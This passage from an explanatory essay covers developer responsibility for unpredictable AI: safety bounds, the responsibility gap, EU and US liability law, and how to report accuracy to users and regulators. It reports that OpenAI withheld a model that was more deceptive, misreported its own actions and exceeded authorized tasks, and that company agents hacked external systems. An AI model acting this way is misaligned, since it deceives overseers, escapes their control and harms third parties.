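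The forecasts also assume that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks that assumption. Although 90,000 requests is a hundred times the size of the test, it is a tiny fraction of the requests a popular chatbot receives in a day.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out that such forecasts are estimates without a guarantee. Their method gives a guarantee, but only for a single prompt. It searches for harmful answers and calculates the exact probability of each by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If it finds one harmful answer with a probability of two in a million and two more with a probability of one in a million each, the probability of a harmful answer to that prompt is at least four in a million. A developer who sampled 1,000 answers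 would almost certainly have seen none of these three.

That figure is a lower bound, so it proves that the model is at least that dangerous but can't show that it is safe. Nazeri and colleagues describe using ordinary sampling to get an upper bound, which takes a great many samples when harm is rare. Both bounds depend on the person or system that decides which answers count as harmful.

### Keeping a system off the market

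If none of these assurances is good enough, the developer can decide not to release the system. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back.

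OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described the decision as a trade-off. According to Mint, the new model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. An agent that keeps trying will finish more tasks, but it may also continue when it should stop and ask.

A developer needs much less evidence to withhold a system than to vouch for it, because a few serious failures in testing may justify withholding it, while even a long clean record leaves some risk. But the tests must cover the right faults, and those for OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did not. Outsiders also can't easily check what standard OpenAI applied when it decided not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model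 did worse than the previous one in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name.

By withholding a model, a developer can guarantee that customers will not be harmed by using it, but they also lose everything useful it could have done for them. Withholding it does not make the older model they use instead any safer, or protect people outside the company from what a model does during training. The agent that reached a public chatbot on 20 September ran on an internal research model, not on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further safeguards.

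## Does unpredictability excuse the developer?

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had revealed its faults. But when a system already on the market causes harm that no test revealed, its developer may say that nobody could have known what it would do. We accept that excuse from a driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail, but it is less clear that we should accept it from someone who chose to sell a machine that learns.

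### The learning elevator

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that we should. One of his examples is an office tower whose elevators keep learning from the traffic in the building in order to shorten waiting times. One day they leave an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a business meeting, which causes a large financial loss. Matthias's reasoning about who should answer for this runs roughly as follows:

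1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely have chosen to act differently.
2. Nobody has that kind of control over a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict.
3. The elevators change their own rules while they work, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted this wait.
4. Therefore neither of them is responsible for it, and no one else is either.

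Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap. He thinks we cannot avoid it by giving up learning machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same jobs.

He uses the operating manual to link control to prediction. The manual describes what a machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as described takes over control of it, and responsibility for it, from the manufacturer. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns down the house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode. Nobody can write such a manual for an elevator that will have changed its rules by next month.

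A footnote to the elevator example limits the conclusion considerably. Matthias grants that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling this type of elevator if the manual does not properly disclose its dangers. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. But this point matters most to a developer, who decides what to sell and with which limits and warnings, not how long one executive waits.

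### An unforeseeable act or an unforeseeable kind of harm?

Suppose the elevators answer 10,000 calls a day, and one call in a million leads to a half-hour wait. The manufacturer cannot predict who will face one or when, but it should expect three or four such waits a year in this building, and about 3,650 a year if it equips a thousand buildings like it.

Matthias dismisses figures of this kind. Even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, he writes, that is no guarantee against errors and so no useful answer to the question of responsibility. He is right that a rate is not a guarantee, but a manufacturer that knows the rate and sells the elevators anyway has accepted those waits. It could have prevented most of them, for example with a fixed rule that overrides the learned program and sends the nearest available car to any call that has waited five minutes.

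Matthias's own text supports this reply. He calls errors unavoidable in any system that learns by trial and error, and says that its creator must explicitly permit them. Someone who knowingly permits errors has foreseen that they will happen, though not which particular ones. He also describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer. Its designers cannot predict each diagnosis, but they chose which kind of error would be more common by making the program more likely to alarm a healthy patient than to miss a cancer.

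He also imagines a robot pet that learns it can save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a small child. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the galloping, but any manufacturer could have foreseen that a robot moving around a family's home might hit a child, and could have limited its speed.

Almost any harm looks foreseeable if we describe it loosely enough, so a fairer test is whether the description would have helped the developer choose a precaution. A developer who knows that the robot may run into a child can limit its speed and add a sensor. Knowing only that something may go wrong leaves the developer with few precautions other than not selling the robot.

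Some harms are real surprises even by this test. Emergent misalignment was one, but surprise became a weaker excuse once researchers published the result in 2025. Likewise, now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, developers of similar agents cannot call a break-in an unforeseeable kind of harm, even if they cannot predict the target.

### Answering for what one does not control

Marino and Tamburrini accept that moral blame requires control, but they argue that legal responsibility does not, since the law has long made people answer for damage they did not control. Parents may have to pay for damage their children cause, pet owners for their animals, and factory owners for their workers. (Nadella compares AI models with powerful employees, which suggests that companies that use the models could be responsible in a similar way.) Producers answer for their goods on even less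 direct grounds, under the old principle that whoever takes the benefits of an activity also bears its burdens. On this view, society can compensate a victim without first finding a culprit, but it must decide which kinds of damage it can tolerate and how to share the cost.

These comparisons support different conclusions. Marino and Tamburrini describe parents as responsible when they have failed to educate or supervise a child properly, which was within their control. A producer may have to pay even without such a failing. A developer is more like a producer than a parent, because it designs the product, sells many copies and can add the cost of accidents to the price. If 10,000 robots cause two accidents a year at €50,000 each, that adds €10 a year per robot.

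Matthias could fairly answer that this settles who pays, not who deserves blame. But he made a broader claim in his paper, where he treats moral and legal responsibility together and says that traditional concepts cannot bridge the gap.

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that technology could not produce the responsibility gap by itself. People would have to build and accept machines that nobody understands or controls, and then separately decide to accept that nobody answers for them. The machines' complexity does not force either decision.

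Johnson describes accountability as a relationship in which some people owe others an explanation and may face consequences if it is not good enough. After an accident, we can ask the designers whether the design was adequate, the manufacturer whether the parts met their specifications, the writers of the instructions whether they explained the product, and the users whether they followed the instructions. She sees good reason to keep people responsible, because doing so pressures developers to make their products safe. But she allows that a responsibility gap could arise if those who want one persuade everybody else.

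Companies are already negotiating such arrangements. According to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause may decide which of the two companies bears a loss, but it would not normally bind a stranger whose computer the agent damaged, because the stranger never signed the contract.

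Johnson's argument shows that we can hold developers responsible, but not that doing so is fair. It is fairer if developers know the terms of that responsibility beforehand, because they can then price the risk, add safeguards or decide not to sell.

### Four different gaps

Part of the dispute comes from people using "responsibility" to mean several things. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds, any of which can be absent when the others are present.

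| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A crash with an automated driving system that no individual could predict or prevent |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own actions to others | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | A government bases decisions on a private company's AI system |
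| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers or managers look only at the technical benefits of AI |

Matthias's argument concerns culpability. Compensation would help the victim of the crash but would not give the patient an explanation. Unpredictability is also not always the cause of responsibility gaps. A company can keep a predictable program secret, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that systems that do not learn can create gaps too. The manager who never thought about harm has no excuse, because failing to ask what a system might do is different from being unable to find out.

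Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take the culpability gap seriously. When many people and companies contribute to a system, each may have a legitimate excuse, and people who can regularly avoid blame have less reason to be careful. The philosophers Simpson and Müller argue that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that we accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They would accept the same for AI, provided that the risk is as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming the answer. Engineers broadly know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people disagree about what it means for a learning system.

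### What developers said in 2019

Before chatbots were common, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019). The companies' work included medical software, industrial software and vehicles. All six interviewees were concerned about unpredictable behaviour, and the study concludes that developers regarded some unpredictability as inevitable with machine learning.

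They had taken practical steps against it. The medical company had removed some functions and narrowed its use of machine learning, and its representative said they had so far been able to explain all the faulty results. Another company used its system only in confined spaces. Plans for dealing with a mistake ranged from backup systems to little more than reacting and apologising.

The developers generally felt that once they had taken such measures, users were responsible for their own safety. They expected a doctor, for example, to judge the system's output critically. But they also thought that users would gain little from technical details of how the system worked. These views are hard to reconcile if, as Matthias argues, operators take over responsibility because the operating manual tells them what to expect. A developer who leaves this information out passes on the responsibility without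 the knowledge that would justify it.

Six interviews from 2019 cannot show how common this attitude was, and still less how common it is now.

### Fault, strict liability and defective products

A court can award compensation without settling the philosophical dispute. Suppose a household robot has learned to carry kettles quickly and spills boiling water on a visitor. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe three legal routes to compensation.

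Under fault-based liability, the visitor has to prove that the developer caused the injury intentionally or negligently. To prove negligence, the visitor must establish how careful the developer should have been and that it fell short. Unpredictability is a serious defence, because a developer is not usually careless for failing to guard against a danger that no careful developer would have foreseen. But the developer would have to show that spilled kettles in general were unforeseeable, not just this spill.

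Under strict liability, people who use dangerous objects or carry on risky activities for their own purposes bear the loss if the risk causes harm, however careful they were. The injured person only has to prove that the injury came from that risk.

Under product liability, the visitor has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. In EU law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect.

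Each route still requires the visitor to prove what caused the injury. Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that, with a learned system, an expert could struggle to prove fault or defect even if the developer cooperated fully and handed over its documentation, training data and logs. A developer can therefore benefit from having built an opaque and unpredictable system even where the law does not accept unpredictability as an excuse. Their paper proposes easing the victim's burden of proof.

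### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has since rewritten its law with such systems in mind. The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces one from 1985 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, and the old rules continue to cover earlier ones.

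A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. The Directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This is close to a direct answer to Matthias, because the elevator's manufacturer chose to sell a product that could learn behaviour the manufacturer could not predict.

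A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This would be generous to developers of systems that keep learning after delivery, because the parameters will have changed by the time of an accident. The Directive therefore does not allow this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still send updates to a product counts as having control of it.

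The Directive also makes proof easier. If the visitor presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the robot obviously malfunctioned in normal use, which arguably includes pouring boiling water over a visitor. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the visitor may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

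Unpredictability can still excuse a manufacturer under one defence. The manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product reached the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. "We could not predict this spill" would therefore be a poor defence if researchers already knew that robots rewarded for speed tend to spill things. A fault as surprising as emergent misalignment might have qualified in 2024, but it would now be much harder to call undiscoverable, especially in a system that the developer still updates. Courts have not yet decided how this defence fits with the preamble's statement about unexpected behaviour.

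The answer may also differ between countries, so a robot maker has to check each national version of the Directive. The Directive mostly forbids member states to set stricter or more lenient rules than its own, but under certain conditions they can remove the defence for undiscoverable defects. Finland and Luxembourg had done so under the 1985 directive.

Many of the losses in this debate fall outside the Directive. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. Matthias's executive, who missed a meeting, and an applicant whom the bank's loan model wrongly refused could not use it to recover their financial losses. They would have to rely on other law, such as contract, discrimination law or national rules on fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

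### The Hawley and Murphy bill

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, but Dickinson Wright argues that existing law already leaves little room for blaming the software. An influential summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own wrong answer. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline to what the chatbot had told a customer.

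Unpredictability works better as an excuse under laws against hacking, which generally require intention or knowledge. A company that did not know its agent was breaking into a computer has a reasonable defence. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is testing a similar question by suing OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It says the company cannot escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". OpenAI points out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. These are mainly arguments that it acted responsibly once it knew of the problem.

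On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face criminal and civil liability for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Those who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would also be liable. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop offences.

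The legal test for developers concerns what the agent can do, not whether anyone foresaw a particular attack. If a developer's own evaluations show that an agent can break into computers, the developer could not defend itself by saying that it never expected the agent to attack a particular victim. It could still argue that its safeguards were reasonable, so the bill is milder than the principle Hawley invokes for it. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes that principle as "if you break it, you pay for it", which would be strict liability.

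The hard part would be deciding what counts as a reasonable safeguard. At a Senate hearing the day before the announcement, METR's president, Chris Painter, warned that agents act so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). In 2004, Matthias made a similar observation about supervision and took it as a reason not to blame the maker. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, thinks developers would train their agents more carefully if they knew they would be liable.

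The bill was not yet law on 9 November, when Dickinson Wright discussed what would happen "if it passes". *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced, while other reports describe it only as announced. If Congress does not pass it before the term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes their future AI policy as unclear. President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, could also veto a bill.

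Other proposals would help victims more directly. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, would class AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

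## How should developers tell users that outcomes vary?

Even Matthias conceded that a manufacturer might be responsible for not disclosing a learning elevator's dangers. A developer who can't predict what a system will do in each case may still know how often, how badly and under what conditions it fails, and can tell users that.

### Why "AI can make mistakes" is too little to act on

Many chatbots carry a notice that AI can make mistakes. The notice is true whether a chatbot errs once in ten answers or once in ten million. It is also the same for every answer, so it cannot help users decide which answers to check. A user who takes it seriously has to check them all, and then the chatbot may save no time.

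There is little evidence that notices saying AI can make mistakes change what people do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of people who used AI advice to get something done, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students using ChatGPT to help with diagnoses took its advice about as often whether or not they saw a notice that it can make mistakes. Spearing and colleagues found that a warning about AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

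The review distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. A general notice may make people doubt an answer without showing them what to check or where. Describing where a system tends to fail looks more promising. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues still call the evidence limited, because few studies have tested a real organisation's chatbot, and most recorded only whether people acted on the answer.

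People may also stop reading a notice they see every day. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short pieces of advice that came with a notice in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top, or with no notice. How the notice was displayed made no significant difference to how much people thought it had influenced them. This is weak evidence, because people who saw no notice still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, against 3.40 for the bold notice.

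People may ignore routine notices. Developers can reduce this problem by showing a warning only when there is a reason for it, such as when a user uploads a kind of document the tool often misreads. If the tool nearly always fails on such documents, it should reject them.

### What "95% accurate" leaves out

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads hospital letters and identifies which ones ask the patient to book a follow-up appointment. Patients use it at home, and clinics use it to sort their post. The company tested it once, on 1,000 letters from Hospital A, and it classified 950 correctly. The company advertises it as "95% accurate".

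The arithmetic is correct, but the 1,000 letters are only a sample. For an observed rate *p̂* in *n* cases, a common formula for the 95% confidence interval, called the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With *p̂* = 0.95 and *n* = 1,000, the interval runs from 93.5% to 96.2%. (Hoeffding's more cautious inequality would give a wider one.)

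The company then ran the same letters through the tool again, for a total of five runs. The tool got 880 letters right every time, 100 right only some of the time, and 20 wrong every time. If its accuracy averaged 95%, it must have got those 100 letters right 70% of the time on average. So a typical run has 50 errors, of which 20 occur in every run and 30 are on letters the tool sometimes gets right.

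A clinic can use this to catch errors. Suppose the tool was right about half of the 100 unstable letters in four of five runs, and about the other half in three. On average, two of those runs will give different answers for 50 letters and the same wrong answer for 25, including the 20 that the tool always gets wrong. If the clinic runs every letter twice and a clerk correctly reads the 50 with conflicting answers, 25 errors remain instead of 50. More runs would not reveal the 20 letters that the tool always gets wrong.

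The company also tried the tool at Hospital B, where the letters have a different layout. It got 178 of 200 letters right, or 89%, with an interval from 84% to 93%. The error rate was 11%, more than double the 5% at Hospital A. The interval from Hospital A does not account for this distribution shift.

A single accuracy figure also combines errors with very different consequences. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 letters asked for a follow-up, and in the first run the tool missed 15 of these requests and raised 35 false alarms. About one in 45 of its 680 "no follow-up" answers was therefore wrong. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary phone call for the patient, but a missed request could delay treatment, and one of the 15 missed requests was for an urgent scan.

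### Rewriting the claim for a patient and for a clinic

A patient with one letter needs to know how far to trust the answer and what to do next. The company could show this next to the answer:

> This tool checks your hospital letter for a request to book a follow-up. In our test, it got 5 in every 100 letters from Hospital A wrong (the true figure is probably between 4 and 7) and 11 in every 100 from Hospital B. If you ask twice, you may get different answers. The worst mistake we found was a missed request for an urgent scan. If the tool finds no request for a follow-up, we recommend reading the last paragraph of your letter or ringing the clinic before you rely on the answer. These results are for the March 2026 version. We will post new ones here whenever we change the tool.

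Both error rates are per 100 letters, so the patient can compare them directly. A clinic needs more detail because it has to decide whether to use the tool and how to organise the checking.

| What the clinic needs to know | What the company could report |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Typed letters in English from Hospital A. We have no results for handwritten letters. |
| Accuracy | Right about 950 of 1,000 letters in one run (95% interval 93.5% to 96.2%) |
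| Kinds of error | Missed 15 of 300 follow-up requests and raised 35 false alarms. "No follow-up" was wrong 15 times in 680 (1.3% to 3.6%). |
| Repeated runs | Over five runs, always right about 880 letters, sometimes right about 100, never right about 20 |
| Another site | Right about 178 of 200 letters at Hospital B (84% to 93%) |
| Worst failure seen | Missed a request for an urgent scan |
| Updates | These results apply to version 2.1 only. We will report new totals and how many individual answers changed. |
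| What to check | Test the tool on your own letters first. Then run each letter twice and read those with conflicting answers. At Hospital A, this would leave about 25 errors per 1,000. |

Patients and clinics get different advice on checking because a patient can read one letter in a minute, while a clinic that reread every letter marked "no follow-up" would have to read 680 in every 1,000. The clinic should also find out how well its staff do without the tool. A tool that misses 15 requests in 300 is an improvement if a clerk misses 30, but not if the clerk misses only three.

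The company should report changed answers because an update can alter many of them without affecting overall accuracy. If the update corrects 30 errors and introduces 30 new ones, accuracy is still 95%. But staff who had learned which letters to double-check would now be checking some of the wrong ones.

### Does a range make people trust a figure less?

Developers may worry that people will trust a figure less if it comes with a range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this with news-style texts about statistics. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the figure with a sentence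 saying that it could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows average trust on a seven-point scale.

| What people read | Trust in the figure | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to trust in the figure or trust in its source, while the vague sentence reduced both. Across four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, the range reduced trust in the figure by a small 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague sentence reduced it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

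The researchers also ran a trial on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment. Readers who saw the 3.9% rate followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure was less certain than readers who saw the rate alone did, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians behind it about as much.

Other results showed that adding only the word "estimated" did not make people see a figure as less certain, so a developer who claims "an estimated 95%" accuracy has told users almost nothing about the uncertainty. In one experiment, a range reduced trust only when it was given without a central figure. A wider range did not make people see the figure as significantly less certain, possibly because they had no way to judge what counts as wide. For the same reason, patients may learn more from a comparison between two hospitals than from a range alone.

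These experiments used official statistics, which readers rarely have to act on, so people might react differently to a range given by a medical tool. Other research has had mixed results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw one number.

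Some loss of trust may also be justified. Someone who thought the hospital-letter tool was exactly 95% accurate everywhere should trust it less after learning about Hospital B. Disclosure does harm if it leads people to stop using a tool that does better than they would without it, which is another reason to publish how the tool compares with people working without it.

### Telling users which answers are doubtful

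Developers could also show users how likely each answer is to be right. A language model's token probabilities contain some information about which answers are correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches users.

In experiments with 301 people and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o), each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations. They estimated the probability that each answer was right. With the models' usual explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own probabilities had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. On multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. Longer explanations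 made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting errors.

The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their confidence to match the wording. To simulate a system whose wording always matched its internal probability, the team kept only the responses where the two matched. For those responses, people's confidence was much closer to the models' accuracy.

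But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on about 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little if the user has no better source, so a warning should also tell people where they can check the answer. Unlike the people in this experiment, a patient may be able to read the letter or ring the clinic.

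The models in this study are now old, and the researchers chose questions of widely varying difficulty, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Newer models still misjudge their own accuracy. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, reports that current models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites evidence that models working in English are less accurate when they use words that express certainty.

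A developer should therefore check a model's stated confidence before showing it to users. If the hospital-letter tool marks 400 test answers as "sure" and 340 of them are right, its "sure" answers were right 85% of the time. The company could then show that percentage instead of the word, as long as it rechecks the figure after each update.

Making an answer easier to check may also help. According to Blanchard and colleagues, explanations in one experiment made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. The tool could highlight the sentence that asks for a follow-up, so the patient can check it in seconds. Highlighting is less useful when the tool misses a request, because it has no sentence to highlight.

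### The Workado and Pieces claims

American authorities have acted against companies, including Workado, over their accuracy claims. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was more than 98% accurate across all types of text. According to the Federal Trade Commission's case summary, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the model's training suited it only to academic writing, but customers submitted marketing copy. The tool was right only about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-written text.

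Even if the tool did well on academic writing, the claim would have been misleading because it left out the conditions under which the tool worked. CyberScoop reported that the complaint also alleged Workado had taken the model from Hugging Face rather than building or training it. A company that sells someone else's model needs test results for the kind of text its own customers submit.

A rate of 53% is not enough to justify a Federal Trade Commission official's description of the tool as no better than a coin toss. If the rate covers only AI-written text, we also need to know how often the tool wrongly flagged human writing. A detector that flags 53% of AI text would be useful if it flagged no human text, but worthless if it also flagged 53% of human text.

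Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order bars Workado from making accuracy claims for such products unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the order. The proposed version also called for Workado to publish a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. Other developers could voluntarily publish such descriptions so that buyers can see which kinds of text an accuracy figure covers.

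Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. In 2024 it settled with the Texas attorney general, who alleged that its products were less accurate than it had advertised. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and Pieces claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%. (A hallucination is a plausible but false output.)

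A rate of 0.001% is one in 100,000. By the rule of three, a company would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no critical errors to support the claim from test results alone. At three minutes each, the checks would take 15,000 hours. Pieces had announced that its software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, which at exactly that rate would include about 54 critical errors.

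The rate also depends on what counts as "critical". Pieces replied that the settlement did not mention the safety of its products and concerned only how it reported hallucination rates. It added that no industry-wide system classified such errors by risk, as Alder reported in The HIPAA Journal. Without a shared standard, a developer should publish its own definition with examples, because one reviewer may consider a wrong dose critical while another considers it severe.

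### Who has to do the checking?

Disclosure can also become a way for developers to blame users, because a company that has warned people to check every answer can treat each error they miss as their fault. Professionals do sometimes have to answer for what they fail to check. Blanchard and colleagues describe several cases in which courts sanctioned lawyers for submitting AI-invented citations. But a company can't necessarily pass the same duty on to its customers.

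In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's answer. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Its reply linked to a page with the correct policy, which ruled out claims after travel.

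Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on its website. The tribunal said the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

The decision is only modest evidence of how other courts would treat a self-learning system. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used or produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. A company that had put a specific warning beside the chatbot's answer might have had a better defence.

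Whatever a court decides, the developer should ask users to do only the checks they can realistically carry out. In the hospital-letter example, the company can reasonably ask a patient to read the last paragraph of a letter, but it can't expect the patient to know that letters from Hospital B cause twice as many errors unless it has told them.

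## What should developers tell regulators, and what does the law require?

A regulator can ask for the evidence behind the hospital-letter tool's error rates, whereas a patient has to take the company's word for them. The regulator also needs more detail than any one customer does, because its decisions affect everyone who uses the tool, including people who never read the notice.

For example, a regulator should ask how many versions of the tool the company tested. Suppose the law set a pass mark that a tool just below standard would reach by luck one time in 40. If the company tested ten such tools, each on fresh letters, there would be a 22% chance that at least one would pass. If the company then reported only the version that passed, the regulator would not know about the other nine. The regulator should also ask how the company chose its letters and who decided what the right answers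 were.

The regulator also needs raw counts. A claim that the tool finds 95% of follow-up requests could mean 19 out of 20 or 285 out of 300, and the larger sample is much stronger evidence. With the counts, the regulator can calculate the confidence interval itself and combine results from several companies.

Regulators can compare the testing gaps that different companies disclose. When a company admits that it has no results for handwritten letters, its customers know to be careful, but if five companies admit it, the regulator learns that perhaps nobody has tested such a tool on handwriting, and can ask for a test. Similarly, forty clinics might each see one missed request for an urgent scan and put it down to bad luck, and only someone who collects reports from all of them would notice the pattern.

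### What the EU will require of a loan model

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, such as the bank's loan model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026, Official Journal of the European Union), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk rules address.

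It also postpones those rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply to systems such as the loan model from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

| Article | What the developer must do | What this could mean for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Give the bank instructions that state the expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could change it | "Wrong about 100 of 2,000 test applicants. Less accurate for the self-employed." |
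| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness, and keep performance consistent throughout the system's life | Retest the model when interest rates rise |
| 15 (systems that keep learning) | Eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs | Lend to a few people the model would refuse, to find out whether they repay |
| 43 | Assess the system again after a substantial modification | Reassess the model before selling it for a new purpose |
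| 72 | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life | Compare decisions with repayments every month |

Article 13 covers much of what the clinic needed to know about the hospital-letter tool. The developer must say which measures of accuracy it used and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. The article doesn't explicitly mention run-to-run variation, although a developer could hardly state the accuracy users can expect from a chatbot without accounting for it.

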